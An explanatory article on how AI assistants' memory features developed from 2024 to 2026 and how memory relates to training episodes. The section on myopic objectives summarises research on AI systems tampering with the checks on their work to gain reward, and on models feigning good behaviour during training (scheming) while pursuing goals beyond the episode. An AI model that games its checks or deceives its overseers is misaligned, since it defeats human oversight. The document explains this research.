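# Memory, long-running agents and continual learning in AI assistants, 2024 to 2026

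## What did it mean for an assistant to start afresh with every chat?

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. The best known are ChatGPT from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic, Gemini from Google, Copilot from Microsoft and Meta AI. Each runs on a large language model, a neural network that produces text piece by piece. Until early 2024 most of these assistants kept nothing from one chat to the next, acted only when a user wrote to them, finished each task within minutes and never changed through use. Between 2024 and 2026 the major developers removed the first three limits in their products and announced that they meant to remove the fourth.

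Memory saves people from explaining the same job or project in every chat. It also matters for an argument in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm. According to that argument, a system whose training consists of short, separate stretches of behaviour has little reason to plan beyond them. Whether memory weakens the argument depends on what started afresh in the older chatbots.

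### Fixed weights and a limited window

A neural network consists largely of numbers, called weights, that training sets. In the longest phase of training, a program feeds the network a vast quantity of text, compares its prediction of each next word with the actual word, and adjusts the weights to improve the prediction slightly. Ordinary use does not change the weights. When a user sends a message, the servers run the text through the network, add the next token it predicts (a word or part of a word, on average about three quarters of one), and run the whole text through again, repeating this until the reply is complete.

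The software developer Simon Willison (2024), in *Training is not the same as chatting*, compares a language model to a stateless function, which takes in text, returns text and keeps nothing. He quotes Jason Clinton, an Anthropic engineer, as saying that tens of thousands of identical servers load the same model file, which never changes once loaded. So two strangers got the same model, and so did one person on two different days, until the developer released a new version.

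A chatbot of 2023 could follow a conversation because the software around the model sent the entire conversation again with every new message. With the third question, for example, the model also received the first two questions and their answers, all as one long text. The text that a model can read at one time is its context window, and text outside it has no effect on the reply. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page for software developers, compares the window to working memory and counts the reply as part of the window.

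Context windows were small at first. OpenAI's *GPT-4*, the launch page for its main model of 2023, gives a size of 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words. A version with limited access held 32,768 tokens, about 50 pages. When a conversation outgrew the window, its opening dropped out, so a chatbot could lose track of what had been said earlier in the same chat. Claude's main models of late 2026 hold a million tokens, about 120 times as many as the standard GPT-4, although Anthropic warns that accuracy falls as the window fills. A bigger window lets a chat run longer but doesn't carry anything over to the next one.

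A session is one conversation or run, from the user's first message (or a trigger such as a timer) to its end. Suppose a user told ChatGPT on a Monday in 2023 that she was allergic to peanuts. For the rest of that session, her message stayed in the context window and could affect every recipe. On Tuesday she opened a new chat and asked for a satay sauce. The window now held only the developer's standing instructions and her question, and the model's weights had not changed since Monday, so ChatGPT had no way to recall the allergy. Here, "reset" means a deployed assistant's return to the same starting state at the beginning of a session.

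A chatbot could answer the same question differently in two new chats, because it picked among likely words partly at random. ChatGPT users could also write custom instructions, a short text that went into every new chat. Coyne (2023), in *Why a neural network forgets*, pointed out that chat platforms typically kept past threads as text, but the model did not use them to recall earlier conversations. A developer might train a later model on some of those threads if its terms allowed it, but users could not count on that to make the assistant remember an allergy.

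OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists among the model's limitations that it "does not learn from experience". But Willison had heard from people who spent weeks pasting information into ChatGPT in the hope of training a better bot, which he called a waste of time. He also said that starting a new chat might help when the model kept repeating a mistake or refused a reasonable request.

Developers gave assistants memory between sessions without changing the model's weights. Software stores some text from one session and puts it into the context window of a later one. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, for instance, starts a session by loading up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of notes from earlier sessions. If its notes are deleted, it starts afresh again. *The Memory Trap* (2026), a study of how such notes can mislead the agents that write them, describes persistent memory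 as becoming a standard component.

### What an episode is

Text prediction alone yields a model that continues documents. To make an assistant of it, developers add reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions, receives a number as reward and shifts towards whatever earned more. An episode is the stretch of behaviour whose rewards the training procedure adds up in order to judge the actions taken in it. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online course on the subject, also gives the names "trajectory" and "rollout". In the simplest case training tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

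J = E[r_0 + r_1 + ... + r_T]

Here r_0 is the reward at the first step, r_T is the reward at the last, and E is the average over all the ways an episode might go, since the model's choices and the world's responses both involve chance. The sum stops at step T, the episode boundary, so effects that appear later are neither rewarded nor penalized. For example, a chess program that gets one point for a win gets that point even if its opponent never wants to play again.

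Other versions have no fixed last step and shrink distant rewards instead. They multiply the reward at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35 per cent as much as an immediate one.

Early chatbots were trained on very short episodes. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors ranked four to nine candidate replies to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. In each episode of reinforcement learning, InstructGPT was given a random customer prompt and wrote one reply, and the episode ended with a reward based on the reward model's score. If the whole reply counts as a single action, T is 0 and the formula reduces to J = E[r_0]. The reward did not depend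 on what the customer did with the reply or asked next.

### Myopic training objectives

A myopic (short-sighted) training objective gives no credit for effects beyond a short horizon, which in the strictest form is a single step. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, scores each action by its own reward alone, which is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to 0.

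Some safety researchers value myopic objectives because rewards never capture exactly what people want. If training adds up reward over many steps, a system can learn to use the early steps to make later reward easy to get, for example by tampering with whatever checks its work. Under a myopic objective, that preparation brings no reward. Farquhar and colleagues prove formally that their agent has an incentive to control its present situation and reward, but not later ones. This holds even for tricks that no human would have noticed, which is most of the method's appeal. They acknowledge that the method removes an incentive without guaranteeing how the model behaves, and that it does not fix faults that fit into one step, such as telling users what they like to hear. It may also reduce performance, because a system trained this way misses good strategies that its overseers cannot understand.

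A model trained on a short-horizon objective can still behave in far-sighted ways. Models that learn only to predict the next token still write coherent paragraphs, and an overseer can reward a step today because she expects it to prove useful next month. The method of Farquhar and colleagues excludes rewards that depend on what actually happens next month. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might feign good behaviour during training, gives a more worrying example. A model that learns to collect gold coins within ten minutes could come out of training with the goal of collecting them for ever, because the longer goal may score just as well within the ten minutes.

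### The episode is not the session

The end of a chat may not be the end of an episode, because "episode" has two meanings, which Carlsmith separates. An "intuitive episode" is a natural-looking unit that people decide to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a user's interaction with a chatbot. The "incentivized episode" is the span over which training actually penalises a model for neglecting consequences. The two can differ even when they look alike, as they do when the reward comes at the end of the unit, the environment then resets, and nothing done in one unit has an obvious way to affect the next. If training ran from January to July 2023, the incentivized episode cannot have been longer than those six months, but how much shorter it was depends on the details of the training procedure. Carlsmith advises examining those details closely before taking any comfort.

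In the chatbots of 2022 and 2023, a training episode and a chat session roughly coincided. They matched exactly when a user asked one question and left. In a longer chat, an episode of the InstructGPT kind covered only one reply, but both episode and session were short and neither extended into the next chat. Episodes were short because developers could collect rankings of single replies without waiting to see what happened next. Each chat started afresh because a model with fixed weights and an empty context window has nothing to carry over. The two choices were independent, so there was no guarantee that episode and session would continue to coincide.

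A change to the product therefore need not move the episode boundary. A company can add stored notes to an assistant and still train the model one reply at a time, or it can lengthen the training episodes without changing the chat window. The safety argument depends a good deal on which combination developers choose.

### Four limits on an assistant

People who speak of the boundary between one chat and the next may mean any of four limits. All four concern the assistant in use and do not specify how its developer trained it. The sections on products cover them in the order below.

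In one example in OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), a kindergarten teacher has 25 students and prefers 50-minute lessons with follow-up activities. If the chatbot has no memory, she has to repeat this each time she plans a lesson, unless she has written it into her standing instructions.

A chatbot in 2023 also ran only when someone sent it a message. A user who wanted concert tickets could ask it how the sale worked, but the chatbot would do nothing when the sale opened on Friday at nine.

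The length of a single run is another, separate limit. A family that is moving house might want an assistant to check the websites of thirty schools and compare the schools in a table. Older chatbots stopped after one reply, so the family had to check the websites themselves and come back with the next question. An agent that uses tools over many steps can keep working all afternoon without any memory of earlier sessions.

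Last, using an assistant may or may not change the model's weights. A new bookkeeper who receives the same correction every week eventually stops making the mistake without needing a note. An assistant with stored notes is closer to a bookkeeper who reads a list of past corrections each morning and has otherwise learned nothing. The list may work very well, but only a lasting change in the model counts as continual learning in the strict sense.

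A developer can lift any one of these limits without lifting the others. For example, a reminder that goes off every Monday needs a clock but no profile of the user.

### Main launches of memory features

Memory was the first of the four to change on a large scale. The dates for ChatGPT up to 2025 come from OpenAI, and *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) gives the dates for ChatGPT's rivals up to March 2026. The sections on scheduled functions and long-running agents give the dates for those products.

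- 13 February 2024: OpenAI begins a test of memory in ChatGPT.
- 5 September 2024: OpenAI extends ChatGPT's memory to free, Plus, Team and Enterprise users.
- November 2024: Google introduces "Saved info" in Gemini.
- January 2025: Meta announces a more personalised Meta AI.
- February 2025: Google lets Gemini refer to past chats.
- 4 April 2025: Microsoft presents Copilot Memory.
- 10 April 2025: OpenAI lets ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations, at first for paying users.
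- 3 June 2025: OpenAI begins to offer free users a lighter version.
- 26 March 2026: Google launches a tool that imports memories from other assistants into Gemini.
- June 2026: OpenAI's help pages show a memory summary in ChatGPT.
- October 2026: Meta introduces its Muse Wonder models with "active memory", as reported by El Khyat (2026), in *Meta's new AI wants to remember everything you tell it*.

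## How did ChatGPT's memory grow from saved notes to a profile written in the background?

In 2024, ChatGPT's memory was a list of short notes that the model wrote during a chat, often because the user had asked it to. In the version OpenAI began releasing in June 2026, a background process writes a description of the user from many chats and keeps revising it. OpenAI replaced the underlying model several times in those years, but each model still received the memories as text in its context window. The redesigns changed how and when that text is chosen, which saved users work but made it harder to find out what ChatGPT had kept.

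### Saved memories, 2024

OpenAI began testing ChatGPT's memory on 13 February 2024 with a small portion of free users and subscribers to Plus, its $20-a-month plan. According to the *ChatGPT release notes*, it launched for Plus users on 29 April 2024, though not at first in Europe or Korea. Free users got it in September.

A saved memory is a single fact written as text. The user could tell ChatGPT to remember something, or the model could save a detail without being asked. In one of OpenAI's examples, a parent mentions a toddler who loves jellyfish, and ChatGPT later suggests a birthday card with a jellyfish in a party hat. The model wrote these notes during the chat, and no process reviewed the conversation afterwards for details it had missed.

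OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the 4 June 2026 post that introduced the current design, describes the weaknesses of saved notes. The model needed strong cues before it wrote anything down, and OpenAI compares the result to talking with someone who took a few notes and forgot the rest. The notes also went out of date.

Users could easily check the list of saved notes in the settings, delete single entries, clear everything or switch memory off. They could also tell ChatGPT in a chat to forget something. After feedback from the test, OpenAI added a "Memory updated" notice in September 2024 that linked to the list.

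Deleting a chat did not delete the memories ChatGPT had saved from it. OpenAI stored the notes apart from the transcripts and did not tie a note to any one conversation. If a user mentioned her divorce in March and ChatGPT saved a note about it, that note could still affect a reply in May, even if she deleted the chat in April. If she deleted the note but kept the chat, her words stayed in the transcript. This mattered little until 2025, when ChatGPT became able to draw on old transcripts.

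OpenAI's running example is a trip to Singapore. Under the 2024 design, the user tells ChatGPT to remember that she is travelling there in July, and the model writes a note that is available in later chats. If she discusses hotels in Singapore but never asks ChatGPT to remember the trip, it may not save a note. A saved note also doesn't update automatically when July ends. In OpenAI's example, the user is back home in California and asks for take-out that is still open tonight. ChatGPT answers that it is about 5:19 on Sunday morning in Singapore and recommends a McDonald's delivery there.

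### Past chats as a source, 2025

From 10 April 2025, ChatGPT could also draw on a paying user's past conversations. OpenAI called this "chat history" at the time. In the 2026 post, OpenAI describes the same release as the first version of "dreaming", its name for a background process that goes through a user's chats and writes memories from them.

Users no longer had to ask ChatGPT to remember something for it to use that information in later chats. OpenAI's help page *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of someone who once said he liked Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch; ChatGPT may take the remark into account. But OpenAI warns that ChatGPT doesn't keep every detail of past chats, and recommends saved memories for anything it should always bear in mind.

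The new source, chat history, was harder to inspect than the list of saved memories. Users could read and edit saved memories on the settings page, but they could only turn chat history on or off. OpenAI suggested that users ask ChatGPT what it had gathered. Under OpenAI's current policy, when a user turns chat history off, the company schedules the derived information for deletion within 30 days. The transcripts stay until the user deletes them.

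For the traveller to Singapore, the 2025 design was a clear but partial improvement. If she planned an itinerary in May, ChatGPT could use that chat in June even though she had never said "remember". After her return, newer conversations could outweigh the old note, but the note was still on the list, so the model might receive both the outdated fact and the current one. OpenAI concedes that this version of dreaming was never good enough to work without saved memories.

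The April release did not initially cover the European Union, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. OpenAI extended it to paying users there on 8 May 2025, but they had to turn it on themselves. Elsewhere, paying users who already had memory enabled received the upgrade automatically.

OpenAI brought the change to free users on 3 June 2025. As before, those in the European countries had to opt in, while others with memory enabled got it by default. Free users got a lighter version, which referred to recent conversations and offered what OpenAI called short-term continuity. The version for Plus and the more expensive Pro plan offered a longer-term understanding of the user.

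The list of saved memories could fill up, so on 15 October 2025 OpenAI began letting ChatGPT manage it automatically for Plus and Pro users. The software ranks the notes by factors such as how recent a detail is and how often the user brings up the subject, and moves less important ones into the background. These can include facts that the user deliberately saved. Users can change the ranking, restore earlier versions of the notes or turn automatic management off.

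Two changes in 2026 made it easier to see what information ChatGPT used in a reply. In January, for Plus and Pro users, OpenAI improved ChatGPT's ability to find details in old chats and had it show each chat it used as a source. In May it added a "Sources" button under replies on all consumer plans. The button can show past chats, saved memories and custom instructions, and for some subscribers also stored files and emails from a connected Gmail account. OpenAI cautions that the list may not include everything that influenced a reply.

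### Dreaming replaces the list, 2026

The release of 4 June 2026 made the background process the main system. In its evaluations, OpenAI labels the 2025 design "Saved memories + Dreaming V0" and the 2026 design "Dreaming V3". Users can still switch back to the old list in the settings.

Under the new design, the background process combines information from many conversations into what OpenAI calls a memory state and updates it over time. The software chooses which details matter most. When the user asks something, ChatGPT looks for relevant context only when that is likely to improve the reply. It skips memory for "fast answers", which are quick replies to common factual questions. OpenAI's announcement gives no schedule for the background process, so users can't tell from it how soon a remark will enter the profile.

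In the Singapore example, ChatGPT now automatically changes the entry from "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. When the user asks for take-out, ChatGPT suggests places in her home area in California that are open that evening.

The example assumes that she went. If she cancelled the trip and never told ChatGPT, an update based on the calendar alone could record a trip that didn't happen. The 2024 note would also have been wrong, but the error would have been easy to recognise because the note described a plan with a date in the past.

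OpenAI uses the same trip to show how memory handles preferences. The user asks for help with a few free days after a work trip. Without memory, ChatGPT proposes the usual sights, with dinners at busy food halls. With memory, it uses preferences from her earlier travel chats. It plans a day around the bird park and the night safari because she likes wildlife photography, ranks the food halls last because she dislikes cramped seating, and treats strong air conditioning in the hotel as a requirement.

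### The visible summary and its gaps

Users of the new version can open a memory summary, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes as a page with categories such as work, hobbies, travel and education. Users can type a correction, highlight a passage to fix it, or select "Don't mention this again".

The summary is incomplete by design. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes it as a high-level view that may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or from sources that ChatGPT does not display individually. So if the summary doesn't mention her divorce, the woman who deleted the chat about it can't conclude that ChatGPT has kept nothing on the subject. With the 2024 list, she could at least have read every saved note.

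"Don't mention this again" also does less than a hurried reader might suppose. It makes ChatGPT refer to the information less often but does not delete the source. To remove a fact thoroughly, OpenAI tells users to look in five places:

- the memory summary
- saved memories
- regular and archived chats
- files stored in ChatGPT
- connected apps

Deletions may not take effect immediately, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

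On 12 June 2026 OpenAI added a button that deletes everything shown in the summary and turns memory off. The old chats remain, and ChatGPT may build new memories from them if the user turns memory back on, so a user who wants a clean start has to delete the chats too. Even with memory off, OpenAI may make limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

Deltarune objected to the change in a post on OpenAI's user forum titled *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*. Someone replied that this was not the intention, and distinguished saved memories, which the user controls, from an automatic overview of past context. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's help page, which calls the list "legacy saved memories" and offers it as an alternative to the improved version. The older list is still better for anyone who wants to know exactly what an assistant has stored,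 though it takes more upkeep.

### How OpenAI measured the improvement

OpenAI tests memory against three aims. ChatGPT should carry useful context forward, follow the user's preferences, and stay current as time passes.

For the first aim, evaluators use prompts that ChatGPT can answer well only if it knows a fact about the user. In OpenAI's example, a diver asks what to buy so that an underwater camera's flash sets its own brightness. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general shopping list and leaves the diver to check compatibility, but with memory it names a product that fits the camera, housing and flash units from earlier chats. To test whether it follows preferences, evaluators might check whether its meal ideas for a vegetarian contain meat. To test whether its memory is up to date, they ask questions whose right answer depends on how much time has passed.

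Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's scores for the two later designs, and Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* has the same figures for recall and preferences.

| Aim | 2025 design | 2026 design | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying context forward (factual recall) | 67.9% | 82.8% | 14.9 |
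| Following preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% | 16.0 |
| Staying current | 52.2% | 75.1% | 22.9 |

The new version improved most at staying current, the weakness that the self-revising entries address most directly. If the scores are shares of test prompts that ChatGPT handled correctly, it still failed about one in six recall tests and one in four time tests, and missed the user's preference in more than a quarter of cases. That is a high failure rate for users who no longer check whether its answers fit their preferences, such as a vegetarian diet.

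OpenAI ran these tests on its own product, and they mostly measure whether ChatGPT uses what it has stored. The preference aim does cover requests such as not mentioning a certain person again, but an assistant could do well on all three aims and still bring up a user's hobby in replies where it isn't relevant. If OpenAI tested each yearly version with the language model of its time, part of the gain may come from the better model rather than the memory system.

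OpenAI writes that the model is "rewarded" in the recall test when it uses the relevant context correctly. The word describes an evaluation there, so it doesn't establish that OpenAI trains models on such prompts. Even if OpenAI does, the reward would still be for a single reply, and the episode could stay as short as it was for InstructGPT.

### Cost, rollout and changes since June

Making a saved note takes little extra computing power, since the model writes it during a chat that is already running. A background process has to work through many conversations per person, and ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI reports that it cut the computing power needed to provide dreaming to free users by a factor of about five. It says this reduction made it possible to offer them a version that was good enough and practical at that scale. The reduction also helped OpenAI double the memory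 capacity of Plus and Pro accounts.

The release began with Plus and Pro users in the United States. OpenAI promised to extend it over the following weeks to other countries, free users and subscribers to Go, a cheaper paid plan. The rollout was still under way on 12 June. The release notes give no separate date for Europe, and according to the help page, memory features still varied by plan and region in October 2026.

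OpenAI has not announced another redesign since. Releasebot's *ChatGPT Updates & Release Notes*, which copies the company's notices up to 2 December 2026, lists no new memory system for the autumn. Most changes since June concern where memory applies. In August OpenAI let users isolate an existing project (a folder of related chats and files) so that memory does not pass into or out of it. It also let users give temporary chats, which create no memories unless the user saves them, access to existing memories. In October it introduced locked chats, which can use ChatGPT's existing memory but whose new messages do not personalise ordinary chats while the lock is on.

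OpenAI keeps the new system off by default for some customers. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, an administrator has to make it available, and OpenAI tells staff not to enter patients' health information when using it, because OpenAI's agreement with the customer on protecting that information does not cover the feature.

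## How do Gemini, Claude, Copilot and Meta AI remember, and how do they differ?

Gemini, Claude, Copilot and Meta AI remember as ChatGPT does, through stored text that software adds to later chats. They differ mostly in where that text comes from and how much of it the user can see.

To compare them, suppose a woman asks an assistant for a packing list for a week's hiking and mentions in passing that she has type 1 diabetes. She wants insulin on the list but hasn't thought about whether the assistant should remember her diabetes next month. OpenAI said in February 2024 that it was steering ChatGPT away from saving health details unless the user asked. If the remark gets into ChatGPT's profile of her anyway, the summary she can read may omit it.

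### Gemini: from saved info to past chats

Google started, as OpenAI had, with a list of things to remember about the user. The news site 9to5Google (2025) dates this list, called "Saved info", to November 2024 and gives typical entries, such as a preference for recipes without meat or a need for code in JavaScript. Users could type an entry on a settings page or dictate it in a chat. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives the example "Remember that I don't own a car". A reply that drew on an entry was usually labelled as such, though Google warned that the label was occasionally wrong.

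Gemini began using past conversations on 13 February 2025, two months before OpenAI took a similar step. *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced* (Citron, 2025) announced the feature for English-speaking subscribers. They could ask Gemini to summarise an earlier conversation or continue an old project, and it looked up the relevant chats.

In this first version, the user had to ask. On 13 August 2025, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Temporary Chat’ and ‘personal context’* (2025), Google introduced a setting, on by default, that let Gemini pick up details and preferences from past conversations by itself. Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* gives the example of a user who once discussed a comic book and later asks for a birthday party theme "that's unique to me". Gemini suggests a party built around the user's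 favourite character.

Free users worldwide began to get the feature in February 2026, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users* (2026). Google's *Release Notes* show that the company renamed it from "past chats" to "memories" in March. It reached Britain later in the year, again on by default, as Google announced in *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*. That default is an odd fit with Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (version of 26 October 2026), which lists Memory among the features for which the company relies on the user's consent under European and British data protection law.

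Gemini currently refers to the chats in a user's activity log and generates what Google calls personalised insights from them. Eligible users can open a memory summary to add, correct or delete details, or ask Gemini "What do you know about me?" in a chat.

Google says that while memory is on, Gemini may use sensitive information from chats to personalise replies, and it doesn't promise to exclude health information. The hiker's diabetes could therefore affect a restaurant recommendation in the autumn. To prevent that, she has to delete the chat about the packing list. Otherwise, Google deletes it after 18 months by default. If a human reviewer has already read the chat, Google keeps a copy, detached from her account, for up to three years, even if she deletes the original.

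### Personal Intelligence and context packing

A larger change came on 14 January 2026, when Google offered paying users in the United States a test version of Personal Intelligence, which connects Gemini to Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026) describes standing in line at a tyre shop without knowing his minivan's tyre size. Gemini found suitable tyres, suggested an all-weather set because his photos showed family road trips to Oklahoma, and read his number plate from another picture. The connections are off by default, and the user chooses which apps to link.

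Gemini 3, the model behind the launch, has a context window of a million tokens. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) states that a person's emails and photos alone often exceed that by orders of magnitude. For example, 60,000 emails of 500 tokens each would come to 30 million tokens, or thirty full windows, not counting photos.

Google uses "context packing", which means choosing and condensing the personal data that goes into the window for a given question. Venkatachary gives the example of a user who asks for restaurants near their hotel on an upcoming trip. The model first works out what information it needs, then searches recent emails for the hotel booking and arrival time, and past restaurant reservations for signs of what the user likes. Part of the search uses "dense retrieval", which converts each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings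 get similar lists. A search for the hotel can then find a message that mentions only a room and a check-in time. The software puts the selected data into the window, and the model uses it to write its recommendations.

The reply therefore depends on what the search selects as well as on the model, and an email the search misses cannot affect the reply. Venkatachary acknowledges that a user who asks for a summary of last month's activities may get only a fraction of them. Gemini tries to cite the sources it used, which helps users catch errors but not omissions.

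Saved info and past chats contain what the user told Gemini, but Personal Intelligence also lets it read what other people have sent to the user's inbox. A pharmacy's emailed receipt could reveal the hiker's diabetes even if she never mentioned it in a chat. Google says Gemini aims to avoid unprompted assumptions about health but will discuss the subject if she asks. The system sometimes confuses family members, so a receipt for her mother's medicine might lead Gemini to treat the mother's illness as the hiker's.

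To remove the fact, she must then delete every chat that contains it and disconnect the app it came from, according to Google's help pages in March 2026. If she only disconnects Gmail, Gemini may still find the mention of diabetes in an old chat, and if she only deletes the chats, it may find the receipt again. Even deleting the email may have no effect for some days.

Google doesn't train its models directly on a user's inbox or photo library. Woodward says it trains on things like prompts and replies, after filtering or obscuring personal data. Venkatachary also lists the summaries, excerpts and inferences that helped to answer a prompt. So a line from a clinic's email could reach the training data if an answer used it and filtering didn't remove or obscure it.

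### Claude: separate notes in place of a daily summary

Anthropic also began with a feature that worked only when the user asked for it. From August 2025, some paying users could tell Claude to search their old chats. Claude finds relevant passages, adds them to the context window and shows the search as a step in the conversation. The feature is now on by default in all paid plans.

Anthropic then added automatic memory to Claude in September 2025, for companies on the Team and Enterprise plans. Anthropic's *Bringing memory to teams at work* presented separation between projects as the main benefit after convenience. Each project had its own memory, so a team could keep a product launch separate from its client work. Anthropic called this a "safety guardrail that keeps sensitive conversations contained". Subscribers to the personal Pro and Max plans got memory in October 2025, and free users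 in March 2026.

In Claude's first memory design, software summarised a user's chats every 24 hours and gave the summary to each new chat outside a project. Anthropic replaced this design during 2026. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, as it stood on 23 November 2026, Claude writes separate entries by topic during the chat, so if the user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next conversation takes it into account. A very small number of organisations still have the daily summary.

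OpenAI moved in the opposite direction in the same year, from single notes to a profile written in the background. Claude's users can read, change or delete each topic in the settings. Anthropic says the list contains everything Claude remembers, but OpenAI makes no such promise about ChatGPT's summary.

The new design makes deletion harder, though. Under the old one, deleting a chat also removed its contents from the daily summary. Now the entries from that chat remain, and the user has to delete them separately. ChatGPT's saved memories had the same drawback in 2024.

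Memory is now on by default for all of Claude's personal plans, free and paid. For companies, Anthropic said at the end of August 2026 that memory stayed off until an owner turned it on. Anthropic changed this within a few months, and memory now starts on for each member in most organisations created since 31 October. In older organisations, each member has to turn it on.

Claude's projects also became less isolated, a significant change for anyone who relied on their separation in 2025. In August, each project's memory was still separate from other projects and from ordinary chats. By late November, Claude could use a project's memory in chats outside it, and the project could draw on the user's general memory. Projects still can't read each other's memory. A consultant who discusses a client's planned redundancies inside a project might now see them come up in an ordinary chat, unless she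 has turned off "Use account memory" for that project.

Claude is more cautious than Gemini about saving the hiker's diabetes. By default, it doesn't save details about health, religion, politics or similar subjects. The first time it leaves out such a detail, it shows a notice offering to include sensitive topics from then on. If she accepts, Claude notifies her each time it saves a sensitive detail, and if she later opts out, it removes those details. It never saves certain information, such as immigration status and criminal history, even on request.

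The exclusion covers Claude's notes but not the transcripts of past chats. If she has a paid plan and asks Claude in spring what she packed last time, it can search her old chats and load the whole conversation into its context window, including the mention of insulin, which its notes left out.

Anthropic's policy on training is separate from Claude's memory. Since autumn 2025, people on personal plans have been able to choose in their settings whether the company may train future models on their chats.

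### Copilot at home and at work

Microsoft sells two assistants under nearly the same name. The consumer version, Copilot, gained memory in April 2025. It saves details such as a person's name, interests and goals, but Microsoft says it does not remember "demographic or other sensitive data". By that account, the hiker's diabetes would appear in the transcript but not in Copilot's memory.

Microsoft explained in January 2026 that when a second setting, "Microsoft usage data", is on, Copilot also personalises replies with data from Microsoft's search engine Bing, news site MSN and browser Edge. The promise about sensitive data concerns what Copilot remembers. It is less clear how the promise applies to what someone's searches imply, for example if they have looked up insulin pumps on Bing but told Copilot nothing about their health.

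Copilot users can open a list of saved memories and delete one or all of them, according to Microsoft's September 2026 instructions. Turning off personalisation makes Copilot forget what it had saved from conversations but doesn't delete the conversations themselves. Microsoft notes that this setting doesn't control personalised advertising. *Enable or Disable Copilot Personalization and Memory*, a guide on a forum for Windows users, describes memory as on by default.

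Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version, helps employees with their company's documents and email. Its memory is also on unless an administrator turns it off. According to Microsoft, the memory consists of saved memories, details inferred from chat history, and custom instructions. Microsoft stores these in a hidden folder in the employee's work mailbox on Exchange, its email system. The inferences from chat history were added last. Microsoft (2025) announced a public preview of them for mid-November 2025, and in a September 2026 update it scheduled general release for the middle of that month.

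Because the memories are stored in the mailbox, the employer's rules for mail apply to them. They also fall within eDiscovery, the search that a company runs through its records for a lawsuit or an investigation, as Microsoft pointed out in October 2025. If an employee tells the workplace assistant about her diabetes and it saves the remark, her employer's system then holds a record of her health condition.

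Removing a memory from the work version of Copilot is awkward. Users can delete saved memories in the settings, but Microsoft warns that turning the feature off doesn't delete those already saved. In the consumer version, turning off the corresponding setting does delete them. There is no separate delete button for inferences from chat history. To remove these, users have to turn off personalisation based on chat history altogether or ask an administrator. Microsoft says the deleted inferences come back if users turn it on again within 30 days.

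### Meta AI and the social profile

Meta started from a different position because many users of its assistant already had years of activity on Facebook or Instagram. On 27 January 2025 it announced a memory feature for one-to-one chats with Meta AI. Users could tell the assistant to remember something, and it also picked up details from context. In Meta's example, someone who asks for breakfast ideas and says he is vegan gets vegan suggestions from then on. The feature did not save details from group chats, and users could delete anything it had saved.

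In the same announcement, Meta said that Meta AI could draw on a person's profile and viewing habits in the United States and Canada. For example, it might suggest a nearby country music concert to a parent looking for something to do at the weekend, based on the home town in his Facebook profile and the short videos he had watched. The separate Meta AI app, released in April 2025, used the same information, and could draw on both Facebook and Instagram if the user had added them to one account centre.

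Meta AI draws on data that Meta's users mostly supplied for other purposes, long before the assistant existed. Google's Personal Intelligence is similar, but users have to connect their apps first.

Under the 2025 design, Meta AI could note the hiker's diabetes from context, just as it noted that someone was vegan. Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used conversations with its AI in most countries to choose which posts and ads people see. It does not use topics such as health, religion and politics to choose ads, so her diabetes should not lead to ads for glucose monitors, though her hiking trip may well lead to ads for boots. Google says it does not use Gemini chats to show ads.

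### The five designs side by side

The table gives the latest date for which each statement holds. The Copilot column describes the consumer version unless otherwise noted, and the Meta AI column describes the 2025 design, before Meta introduced active memory in October 2026.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Copilot | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the memory | A background process, from many chats (June 2026) | Google's software, from past chats; the user can add instructions (Oct 2026) | Claude, during the chat, by topic (Nov 2026) | Copilot, from chats (Sept 2026) | Meta AI, from one-to-one chats (Jan 2025) |
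| Sources | Chats, stored files, connected apps (June 2026) | Chats (Oct 2026); Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search if connected (Jan 2026) | Chats and some agent tasks (Nov 2026) | Chats; Bing, MSN and Edge if enabled (Jan 2026) | Chats, Facebook and Instagram (Apr 2025) |
| Default | On for most users, opt-in in much of Europe (June 2025) | Past chats on (2026); connected apps off (Jan 2026) | On for personal plans (Nov 2026) | On, according to a user forum (undated) | On (Jan 2025) |
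| Separation | User can isolate a project (Aug 2026) | Notebook chats follow the general activity setting (Oct 2026) | Projects apart from each other, but open to ordinary chats unless isolated (Nov 2026) | Workplace memories sit in the work mailbox (undated) | Group chats excluded (Jan 2025) |
| What the user can see and edit | A summary that may omit details (Oct 2026) | A summary (Oct 2026) | Every entry (Nov 2026) | A list of saved memories, which the user can delete (Sept 2026) | User can delete memories (Jan 2025) |
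| Use of chats for training | Yes, unless the user opts out (2025) | Yes, while "Keep activity" is on (Oct 2026) | Depends on the user's setting (autumn 2025) | Depends on the user's setting (undated) | Yes (Apr 2025) |

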